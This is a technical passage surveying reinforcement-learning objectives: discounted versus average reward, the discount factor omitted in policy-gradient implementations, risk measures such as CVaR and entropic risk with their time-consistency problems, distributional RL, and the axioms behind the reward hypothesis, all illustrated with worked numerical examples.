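This function gives every policy one number. In a finite MDP it changes continuously with the action probabilities, so it has a maximum over any closed set of policies. In the A/B example at γ = 0.5, the best policy is y if more than 70% of runs start in B and x if fewer do. Discounted RL with a starting distribution is therefore an optimisation problem, and the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong if it covers this version.

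They consider this reply in the same paper and object that it "gives undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". A continuing agent may never return to its starting states, and may spend nearly all its time in states that don't resemble them. At γ = 0.99, the first 458 steps carry 99% of the weight. If the agent runs for a million steps, those 458 are less than 0.05% of its life.

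In the A/B example, suppose the agent starts in B and γ is 0.5. The starting-state score is higher for y, which earns 1 more than x on the first step but then averages 0.4 less per step for as long as the agent runs. After a thousand steps, an agent following y has collected about 301, compared with about 699 under x.

The policy also stops being the best one after one step. The agent is then in A with probability 0.7, and a designer who applied the same score from there, at the same γ, would choose x. *Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a violation of Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy's remaining decisions are also optimal from whatever state the first decisions lead to. According to the paper, the conflict arises with function approximation, particularly when γ is small and runs start in only a few states.

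For episodes of at most $h$ steps, Thomas and colleagues propose averaging the discounted values of all the states the agent visits, with each visit counting equally. A reward then contributes to the value of its own state and of every earlier state in the episode. At γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts once, one on the second step counts 1.9 times, and one late in a long episode counts almost ten times. An agent would therefore give up a reward of 1.5 on the first step for a reward of 1 on the second, which is the opposite of what people usually want from discounting. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their objective sometimes prescribes unreasonable behaviour and doesn't preserve the usual partial order. They had succeeded in optimising it only with simple algorithms.

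A designer could also choose weights that match neither the starting states nor the states the agent visits, for example to make a robot behave well in rare emergencies. Naik and colleagues agree that this could be useful, but regard it as an extension of the RL framework because someone has to supply the weights as extra information.

### When the restarts are real

The two scores are closer than the dispute suggests. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) uses the discounted visitation distribution

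$$d_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

in which a visit at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$. Averaging the one-step reward over this distribution gives $(1-\gamma)J_\gamma(\pi)$. It is also the long-run distribution of a process that, after each step, continues with probability γ and otherwise restarts from $\mu$. Maximising discounted return from $\mu$ is therefore the same as maximising average reward in a task with random restarts.

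In the A/B example, an agent that restarts in B half the time spends 65% of its steps there, so y is the right choice. Without restarts, it spends 30% of its steps in B, so x is right. Which score to use therefore depends on whether the agent actually restarts.

Dewanto and Gallagher list the cases in which γ belongs to the environment. One is random termination that the agent can't influence, such as the machine that may break down at any step. Another is a genuine preference for earlier rewards, as in economics, where $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ acts as an interest rate, so a γ of 0.95 per year corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%. In either case the starting state usually has a meaning too. A replacement machine starts in factory condition, and an investor values future income from today's position.

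| Task | Where γ comes from | Where the starting weights come from | Natural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that fails at random and gets a replacement | The chance of surviving a step | The condition of a new machine | Discounted return |
| An investment | The interest rate | The investor's present position | Discounted return |
| A language model that answers questions | The designer's wish for short answers | The distribution of questions | Discounted or plain total per answer |
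| Cooling a data centre for years | Nothing in the task | Nothing that stays relevant | Average reward |

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* averages a language model's discounted return over a distribution of questions. This gives every policy a single score, so step 4 causes no difficulty. Each answer is a separate episode with a real starting point.

For a data centre, Naik and colleagues have the stronger case. Its operators do not care more about the controller's first hour than about later ones, and nothing in the building corresponds to a γ of 0.99. But average reward is not automatically the right replacement, because a finite loss, such as a single fire, does not change the long-run average.

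The average reward doesn't always have a maximum either. Naik and colleagues write that under average reward there is always an optimal representable policy, but this needs conditions on the MDP. Suppose the taxi must drive with the same probability $p$ in both places. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, it spends half its time in each place and averages $1.5(1-p)$, which approaches 1.5 as $p$ shrinks. At $p = 0$, a taxi that starts in town never leaves and averages only 1. No value of $p$ is therefore best, although the discounted return from town does have a maximum. Their claim holds if the set of policies is closed and each policy in it has a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the start, which their paper assumes among its "mild conditions".

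Discounting also helps with computation, because each discounted Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average-reward update lacks this property and can have several fixed points. This is a reason to use discounting as a solution method, which Naik and colleagues don't rule out, rather than as part of the objective.

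Naik's later wording is milder than the 2019 title. In his 2024 slides, he calls the discounted objective "not well-defined" for continuing control with function approximation, and lists the starting-state distribution as one possible fix. This milder claim is correct when the objective is defined state by state. Whether a task needs average reward instead depends on whether it has real starting states and a real reason to discount.

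### The factor that policy-gradient code leaves out

Starting weights also cause trouble in software. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that raises its score. If the score is the discounted return from the starting states, the direction is

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

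The last factor is the parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely, and $Q_\gamma$ is the discounted value of that action from step $t$ onwards. The outer factor $\gamma^t$ appears because an improvement in the return from step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ when it is counted in the return from the start.

Most programs keep the discount inside $Q_\gamma$ but drop the outer factor $\gamma^t$. If they kept that factor, at γ = 0.99 a decision 458 steps into an episode would get 1% of the weight of the first decision, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the second half of a thousand-step run. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for leaving out $\gamma^t$. Thomas and colleagues report that performance is poor if programmers either include the factor or set γ to 1.

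The A/B example shows what the omission does. When the agent is in B, choosing x instead of y costs 1, and when it is in A, x gains 1. For a run that starts in B, the first step therefore pushes towards y with strength 1, and each later step pushes towards x with an average strength of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the outer factor, the total push towards x is

$$-1 + 0.4(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = -1 + \frac{0.4\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

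which is negative below γ = 0.714, as it should be for the starting-state score. Without the factor, the total is −1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + …, which is positive from the fourth step on. The agent learns x, the choice with the higher average reward.

The omission doesn't always lead to average reward. Thomas and colleagues observe that the shortened update accounts for how a policy change affects the values of states, but not for how it affects which states the agent visits. The update corresponds to the first sum in the product rule above. In the A/B example the second sum is zero, so nothing is missing. In the taxi example the update leaves out the benefit of spending more time at the airport.

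Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, had found the same problem in natural actor-critic algorithms. These train a policy together with an estimate of its values, and measure the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. He showed that several popular ones give biased estimates of the discounted gradient, and argued that the bias makes them better suited to average reward. His argument relies on the strong assumption that the policy doesn't affect the distribution of states.

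### An update that follows no objective

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. A revised version of October 2026 clarifies that the result concerns episodic tasks in which the agent learns from its current policy, and that some MDPs are exceptions. In one-step episodes, for instance, the outer factor is always 1, so dropping it changes nothing.

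Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state the agent continues with probability $p_1$, for no reward, or else stops. In the second state it collects a reward of 1 with probability $p_2$, or else gets nothing. The discounted return is $\gamma p_1 p_2$. For small changes in the two probabilities, the correct gradient and the shortened update have these slopes:

| | Slope for $p_1$ | Slope for $p_2$ |
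|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | $\gamma p_2$ | $\gamma p_1$ |
| Outer factor dropped | $\gamma p_2$ | $p_1$ |

If the second row were the gradient of a function, it would give the slopes of a surface, and any path that returned to its starting point would end at its starting height. On a path that starts with both probabilities at 0, raising $p_1$ to 1 leaves the height unchanged, and then raising $p_2$ to 1 adds 1. Lowering $p_1$ back to 0 subtracts only γ, and lowering $p_2$ back to 0 changes nothing. The path ends $1-\gamma$ higher than it began, so no such surface exists. Nota and Thomas prove this by showing that the mixed second derivatives differ by a factor of γ.

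This isn't a serious problem in itself. Both slopes are positive, so the shortened update still raises both probabilities, as it should. The temporal-difference update isn't generally the gradient of a function either, but temporal-difference learning has good convergence guarantees in some settings.

A different example of theirs does end badly. The agent uses a single probability $p$ of action 1 in every state, and γ is 0:

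| Decision | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

Always choosing action 1 earns 99 in total, and always choosing action 2 earns −99. Action 1 also has the higher immediate reward in the starting state, so it is best with or without discounting. But the shortened update gives the second decision full weight, while the γ inside $Q_\gamma$ leaves out the 100 that follows it. The first decision contributes $2p(1-p)$ and the second $-4p(1-p)$, so $p$, the probability of action 1, falls towards zero and the agent approaches the policy that is worst in both cases. The update fails because it discounts the values but not the decisions. Including the outer factor or using γ = 1 throughout would fix this.

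Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that longer tasks produce similar failures at 0.99 or above. They note that this kind of shared probability occurs reliably when an agent can't observe the full state or uses function approximation. Their examples show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

They also examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, in Stable Baselines, a popular code library. All eight left out the outer factor, but only one of the eight papers mentioned this. Two papers made incorrect claims about the gradient. A third, on Soft Actor-Critic, cited Thomas's 2014 result to claim that such methods optimise average reward, but omitted the condition that the result requires.

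### Why leaving it out often helps

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) investigated why omitting the outer factor works in practice. They compared PPO with and without the factor on simulated robots and scored both versions by discounted return, which should favour the version with it. The version without the outer factor did better in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor.

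They hypothesised that late steps help the network learn useful features, even though late rewards barely affect the score. To test this, they gave one network two outputs. The first controlled the robot and learned with weight $\gamma^t$. The second learned with the remaining weight, $1-\gamma^t$, and never controlled anything, so it could help only through the layers the two shared. This version beat PPO with the outer factor in all eight tasks, and in five of them it roughly matched PPO without the factor by the end of training.

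They then changed the tasks so that late steps would mislead the agent, flipping the sign of every reward once $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, which takes 59 steps at γ = 0.95. Standard PPO did much worse than the version with the outer factor in 10 of 12 tasks, because it gave full weight to decisions under the reversed rewards. The network with two outputs did about as well as the version with the factor. Dropping $\gamma^t$ amounts to assuming that all steps matter equally, which helps when late steps resemble early ones but can make performance much worse when they differ.

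However, most practitioners report undiscounted total rewards. If that total is the true objective, the outer factor should be 1, and practice departs from theory by using a γ below 1 in the value estimate. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of γ from 0.95 to 1 in that estimate. The best was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually hurt performance.

Lower variance explains only part of this. When they gave the value estimator extra sampled transitions, which should have reduced the noise, performance at γ = 1 dropped significantly in four of six tasks. In another test, they replaced discounting with a fixed number of undiscounted steps, and an intermediate number usually worked best. They concluded that long horizons also make it harder for the network to learn good features.

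All of this matters less when the policy is stored in a table. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Laroche and Tachet that the shortened update can still reach the optimal policy in that case, given the true values and transition probabilities. With a table, one policy can be best in every state, so an algorithm can find it even if it weights the states incorrectly.

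## Risk measures in place of the expected return

Nearly all the criteria in the previous sections rank policies by an average of discounted, total or per-step reward. An average treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as equally bad if they lower the expected reward by the same amount. A designer who disagrees can keep the rewards and the discount factor and replace the expectation with a different risk measure.

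### Three ways to penalise risk

The simplest rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$M_\lambda(G) = \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\text{Var}(G).$$

The entropic risk measure uses an exponential, which gives low returns more weight than high ones:

$$\text{Entr}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

As β approaches zero it approaches the mean. When returns follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

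CVaR averages the worst share α of outcomes. We can write it with a threshold $b$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The expectation is the average shortfall below $b$. The best $b$ is the value at risk (VaR), the return that separates the worst share α of returns from the rest.

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The worst 20% of the gamble's outcomes are half 0s and half 12s, so their mean is 6. The formula gives the same value, since with $b = 12$ the average shortfall is 1.2, and 12 − 1.2/0.2 = 6.

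| Criterion | Sure 10 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.8 | gamble |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | 10 | 10.15 | gamble |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 10 | 9.50 | sure 10 |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 10 | 10.42 | gamble |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 10 | 9.91 | sure 10 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 10 | 10.5 | gamble |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10 | 6 | sure 10 |

Each risk-averse criterion can favour either option, depending on its parameter. The choice switches at λ ≈ 0.062, β ≈ 0.092 and α = 0.6.

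The criteria also have different weaknesses. Mean minus variance can rank a free chance of a prize below getting nothing. With λ = 0.1, an even chance of 100 or nothing scores 50 − 250 = −200, while getting nothing for certain scores 0. The entropic measure never does this, but it limits how much a prize can raise the score. At β = 0.1, a gamble with a 10% chance of returning nothing scores at most about 23, however large the prize. CVaR over the worst 10% gives that gamble a score of 0, because it averages only the worst 10% of outcomes, which here are all 0.

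The parameters λ and β also depend on the unit of reward. If a designer switches from dollars to cents, they must divide both by 100 to keep the same preferences, while α does not change.

### Why the expectation suits step-by-step computation

Backward induction works for the expected total reward because that total is the expected immediate reward plus the average value of the next states. The agent can therefore choose well in one state without knowing how much it has earned so far or what would have happened in a state it didn't reach.

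Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which other criteria allow this. They identify two properties that a criterion must have:

1. **Independence.** If A is better than B, then "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" must be at least as good as "B with probability $p$, otherwise C". Without this, the best action in one state could depend on what happens in other states.
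2. **Translation.** If A is better than B, then A plus a constant must be at least as good as B plus the same constant. Without this, the best action could depend on the reward already collected.

The probability of earning at least 12 in total satisfies only the first of the two properties. If the agent has collected nothing so far, the gamble reaches 12 with probability 0.9 and the sure 10 never does. If the agent has already collected 2, the sure 10 is the better choice because it always reaches 12. CVaR satisfies only the second property.

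Marthe and colleagues prove that, without discounting and over a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only exponential utility and its limit, the mean. This is true even if the algorithm stores the full return distribution for every state. The result covers criteria that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, and treats two criteria as the same if they always rank returns in the same order.

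Exponential utility works because $e^{-\beta(r+G')} = e^{-\beta r}e^{-\beta G'}$. Reward already collected multiplies every option by the same factor, so it can't change their order. The recursion for $k$ steps left is

$$V_k(s) = \max_a\; -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta\,(R(s,a) + V_{k-1}(s'))}.$$

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) traces this equation to Howard and Matheson (1972). It also notes that the resulting policy is optimal for every subproblem, which is not generally true of other risk measures.

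The theorem limits what dynamic programming can optimise, but evaluating a fixed policy is easier. Marthe and colleagues note that researchers knew in the 1980s how to compute the variance, or any higher moment, of a policy's return step by step.

### A plan that the agent later abandons

We can turn the choice between the sure 10 and the gamble into a two-stage problem. With probability 0.7 the run ends with a reward of 20, and with probability 0.3 the agent reaches the choice. The designer ranks policies by CVaR over the worst 20% of runs.

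Measured from the start, a plan to take the sure 10 has a CVaR of 10, because all of the worst 20% of runs pay 10. Under a plan to gamble, 3% of runs pay 0 and another 27% pay 12. The worst 20% are then the 3% that pay 0 and 17% that pay 12. Their mean is 2.04/0.2 = 10.2, so the plan to gamble is better.

Suppose the agent then reaches the choice and applies the same criterion to what remains. The gamble is now worth 6, less than the sure 10, so the agent abandons the plan. At the start, the worst 20% of all runs were the worst two thirds of the runs that reach the choice. At the choice, the criterion covers only the worst fifth of those runs, which makes the agent much more cautious.

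A criterion that leads to such reversals is not time-consistent. Mean minus 0.1 times the variance also produces a reversal in the same example. The gamble scores higher than the sure 10 when evaluated from the start (15.07 against 14.90), but lower at the choice. Under the entropic measure with β = 0.1, the sure 10 scores higher both times, with 15.84 against 15.80 from the start.

### Applying the measure afresh at every step

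One way to restore consistency is to redefine the objective. The designer replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with a risk measure ρ, applied again at each step:

$$V(s) = \max_a\; \rho\big[\,R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

Researchers call a risk measure static if it applies once to the whole return, and nested or recursive if it applies at every step. For the entropic measure, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the recursive version always has an optimal policy that does not depend on the time step, while the static version may produce time-inconsistent policies.

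Nested CVaR is a different objective from static CVaR, however. In the two-stage example, the policy that maximizes nested CVaR chooses the guaranteed 10, which gives a static CVaR of 10 when 10.2 was possible.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent works for ten steps and earns 1 at each with probability 0.9, otherwise nothing. Over the worst 20% of runs, its total averages about 7.6, because ten independent failures are very unlikely to happen together. Nested CVaR assigns 0.5 to each step and 5 to the whole run, as though every step fell in its worst 20% of outcomes. An agent maximizing nested CVaR would therefore choose a sure 0.6 per step, which adds up to only 6. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that nested policies are often overly conservative and harder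 to interpret.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

The other repair keeps the static CVaR and gives the agent one extra number, the reward it has received so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the agent needs no other added information.

Their method uses the threshold formula for CVaR. For any fixed $b$, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below $b$. The agent starts with $b$ as its target and subtracts each reward it gets, so the extra number is the amount still missing. With discounting, it also divides by γ, to express the remaining target in the next step's units:

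$$b' = \frac{b - r}{\gamma}.$$

The state and target together satisfy the Markov property, so backward induction works again. A separate search then finds the best starting target $b$. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the undiscounted update, $b' = b - r$.

In the two-stage example, the agent reaches the choice with its target unchanged:

| Target $b$ | Expected shortfall, sure 10 | Expected shortfall, gamble | Choice | $b$ minus shortfall from the start / 0.2 |
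|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | sure 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.1 | sure 10 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.2 | gamble | 10.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.2 | gamble | 6.2 |

The last column includes the shortfall at the choice in only 30% of runs, because the other runs return 20. Its maximum, at $b = 12$, is the correct CVaR of 10.2. An agent that remembers its target of 12 follows the plan and gambles. If it had picked up a reward of 2 on the way, its remaining target would be 10 and it would take the sure 10. The best action therefore depends on the past, but only through the remaining target.

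Muni and colleagues found two practical problems with this method in infinite-horizon tasks. The agent gets no feedback until the end, when it learns its shortfall. Because the Bellman equation has no reward term before then, a value function that is zero everywhere also satisfies it. Value iteration finds the correct solution only if it starts from a function from a special class of unbounded functions, and that condition is hard to enforce with a neural network.

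Their repair pays the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. Its reward is

$$\tilde r = \max(b, 0) - \max(b - r,\, 0).$$

With a target of 12, a reward of 2 earns a credit of 2. A further reward of 12 earns a credit of only 10, because only 10 of the target remains. For a positive target, the credits over a run add up to the starting target minus the final shortfall, so the best policy stays the same. The new Bellman update shrinks errors by a factor of γ from any bounded starting point.

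The target is a continuous number, so the method rounds it to a grid. With a grid spacing of Δ, the resulting loss in CVaR is guaranteed to be at most $\gamma\Delta/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 and rewards between −1 and 0, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires about 400,000 grid points.

In their experiment, a robot crossed a small grid with a penalty of 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater, and its moves sometimes went astray. Each observed move updated all 5,000 target levels, because the change in the target follows from the reward, so one training run covered every level of risk aversion. For small α, the learned policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. As α fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the robot switched from a corridor near the craters to a longer, safer route. They tested only problems small enough to store the values in a table.

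### Published methods that miss the optimum

The reward so far can take any value, so the enlarged state space is awkward to put on a grid. In 2015, Chow and co-workers proposed tracking the current risk level α instead, which is easier to put on a grid because it always lies between 0 and 1. Many later papers built on this method.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau et al., 2023) proved that the decomposition for conditional value at risk can fail to find the optimal policy, however fine the grid of risk levels is. In its counterexample, the risk level α is 0.5 and a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always pays 10.

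If the agent plays safe, the worst half of runs has a mean return of 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the mean is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

To see why, imagine an opponent who decides which half of the probability to count, and tries to make its mean as low as possible. The table shows the lowest mean the opponent can reach for a given share of that half drawn from the first state:

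| Share from the first state | Agent gambles | Agent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

In the real problem, the agent picks a column and the opponent then picks the worst row. That leaves −14 for gambling and 0 for playing safe. The method reverses the order, so the opponent picks a row and the agent then picks the better column. The agent can get 6, 4 or 40 depending on the row, so the opponent picks the row that gives 4. No policy achieves this value, because the agent can't change its action to suit the opponent's choice.

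The method evaluates CVaR correctly for a fixed policy, because there is no action to choose. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier papers missed the mistake. They also found that a similar method for the entropic value at risk, a related measure, gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. A version for plain value at risk works because its formula has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and changing the order of two maximisations doesn't change the result. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far are unaffected.

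In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the errors to a mismatch between the risk levels the recursion assigns to later states and those the true CVaR implies. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy based on the current risk level is optimal for every starting level. A better algorithm can't fix that, so they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

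### How discounting weakens risk aversion

With discounting, even the entropic measure needs a clock. At step $t$ the agent has already collected some discounted reward $c$, and the remaining return $G_t$ counts for $\gamma^t G_t$ in the total. Adding $c$ just shifts the entropic measure by $c$, so only the second part matters:

$$\text{Entr}_\beta(\gamma^t G_t) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta\gamma^t G_t}\big] = \gamma^t\,\text{Entr}_{\beta\gamma^t}(G_t).$$

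The outer factor $\gamma^t$ is the same for every action, so at step $t$ the agent behaves as if its coefficient were $\beta\gamma^t$. Its risk aversion halves with every half-life of the discount factor, because discounting makes later gambles smaller as seen from the start and exponential utility is almost risk-neutral towards small gambles.

Suppose the agent faces the choice between 10 and the gamble at every step, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9:

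| Step $t$ | Effective coefficient | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 8.53 | sure 10 |
| 4 | 0.131 | 9.53 | sure 10 |
| 8 | 0.086 | 10.07 | gamble |
| 20 | 0.024 | 10.63 | gamble |
| 40 | 0.003 | 10.78 | gamble |

The agent takes the sure 10 for the first eight steps and gambles from then on. With γ = 0.99, it would switch to gambling at step 77. A designer who wants the agent to stay equally cautious throughout could use the nested entropic measure, which applies β = 0.2 at every step, so the agent always takes the sure 10.

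A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 loses half its risk aversion every 6.9 seconds and has less than 0.3% of it left after a minute. If the robot restarts the calculation at every step with the original β, it stays cautious but no longer follows the plan that was optimal at the start.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives an example with two decision rules, f with a mean of 2 and the more cautious g with a mean of 1.4. The best policy uses g once and f from then on. The same overview cites a 1976 proof by Jaquette that, in a finite MDP, the optimal policy under this criterion eventually stops changing. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) uses this result to explain why stationary behaviour can eventually emerge even though the optimal policy generally depends on time.

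Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, put a number on the loss from ignoring risk after some step $T'$. If the agent switches to the risk-neutral policy there, it loses at most

$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta_R^2\, D^2}{8},$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the range of the rewards and $D$ is the total discount weight from step $T'$ onwards. With β = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, switching after 20 steps costs at most 0.018.

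CVaR behaves differently, because multiplying all returns by $\gamma^t$ doesn't change how it ranks them. However, the agent divides its remaining target by $\gamma$ at every step, so a positive target eventually exceeds any return the agent can still earn. Every outcome then falls short, and minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the mean. If the target is negative, the agent has already earned more than it needed. Once this surplus exceeds any loss that could still occur, every policy has zero shortfall, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. An agent trained on CVaR alone may therefore behave arbitrarily after a good start.

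Discounting and risk aversion can also interact in less obvious ways. In an example by Moghimi and colleagues, an agent commits to one of six targets, and the more distant ones take longer to reach. They compared exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $1/(1+t)$. Each pair of payoffs below is an even chance:

| Criterion | Best target, exponential | Best target, hyperbolic |
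|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | 20 for sure, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Each of the six combinations leads to a different target. Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and the risk-averse agents a later one. It reduces the value of rewards more over the first few steps and less over long delays, so it favours both the nearest gamble and the distant safe payoffs.

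### Learning from return distributions

The methods so far summarize future rewards with one number per state. Distributional RL instead learns to approximate the whole distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles. With ten quantiles, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the agent stores the gamble as one 0 and nine 12s.

This is enough to estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues measure the error in the learned distribution as the average gap between matching quantiles, and show that it is at most $H^2\Delta_R/(2N)$ for $H$ steps and $N$ quantiles. On a chain of 70 coin flips with 1,000 quantiles, the bound is 2.45, only about twice the measured error.

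Knowing the return distribution is not enough to find the best policy. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that choosing, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR optimises neither the static nor the nested CVaR. In the two-stage example, an agent trained this way would take the sure 10, because it ignores the 70% of runs that did not reach that choice.

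Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine return distributions with Bäuerle and Ott's extra number. They call it the stock, and for CVaR it is the remaining target with the sign reversed, $c = -b$. A learning algorithm for CVaR on these lines works as follows:

1. Each training run begins with a stock $c$ from a range of possible values.
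2. For each action, a neural network takes the state and the stock and outputs $N$ quantiles of the remaining return.
3. The agent adds $c$ to each quantile, replaces positive results with zero, and averages them. This gives minus the expected shortfall. It picks the action with the highest average, apart from occasional random actions.
4. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state, and updates the stock to $(c + r)/\gamma$.
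5. It finds the best next action by the same rule, multiplies that action's quantiles by γ and adds $r$. The learning algorithm then moves the network's quantiles for the original action towards this new distribution.
6. After training, a search over starting stocks finds the one that gives the highest CVaR for the chosen α.

With ten quantiles and a stock of −12, step 3 gives a value of −2 for the sure 10 and −1.2 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. With a stock of −10, the values are 0 for the sure 10 and −1 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 10.

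Pires and colleagues prove that planning with stock and full distributions works over a finite horizon if the criterion satisfies two conditions. The first resembles the independence property above, and the second requires that multiplying all totals (stock plus return) by γ never changes how the criterion ranks them. The expected shortfall in step 3 meets both. CVaR itself fails the first, but the agent can still optimise it because step 6 searches over starting stocks separately. The entropic measure fails the second whenever γ is below 1. Moghimi and colleagues cover that case by making the policy also depend on the time step.

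For discounted tasks without an end, the proof also requires that small changes in the returns cause only small changes in the score. Pires and colleagues show how planning can fail otherwise. Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait a step and receive nothing, and the designer scores it by the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step does not lower the score as long as the agent takes the reward later. This is true at every step, so the agent may wait forever.

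"Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming" introduces DηN, a deep RL agent that adds stock, a running summary of past rewards, to an existing distributional version of DQN. The researchers tested it on small grids and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, they could choose a single trained agent's final score, within a range, by setting the stock's starting value.

Moghimi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated investment problem with an early and a late savings goal. When the late goal was twice as valuable, hyperbolic discounting made a risk-neutral agent much more likely to pay for the early one. The choice of discounting mattered less for strongly risk-averse agents, because they tended to pay for a goal as soon as they could afford it.

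They also trained agents on 50 Atari games under hyperbolic discounting, for 40 million frames each. Agents whose policy took account of the time elapsed scored higher than time-inconsistent agents in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. This comparison tests time consistency rather than risk aversion, and it used three training runs per game. The method so far handles only discrete actions, which rules out most robot control.

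## Which preferences an expected discounted sum can represent

By picking a reward function and a discount factor, a designer ranks every uncertain future the agent could bring about. Some reasonable preferences don't match any ranking a designer could produce this way.

### Four axioms and a condition about time

The standard theory of choice under risk comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

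1. **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** As in the previous section, mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

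Someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $u$. In RL, the outcome is a whole history of observations and actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the four axioms already yield a kind of reward, which is the amount each new step adds to the utility of the history. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before, so computing it may require a complete memory, whereas a Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

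To get a Markov reward, they add a condition called Temporal γ-Indifference. Write $x \cdot A$ for a step $x$ followed by the lottery $A$. In terms of utilities, the condition is

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Putting the same step $x$ in front of two options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. If $\gamma(x) = 1$, the person doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories the step delays, even if one is far better than the other.

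Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if, with the empty history worth 0,

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h).$$

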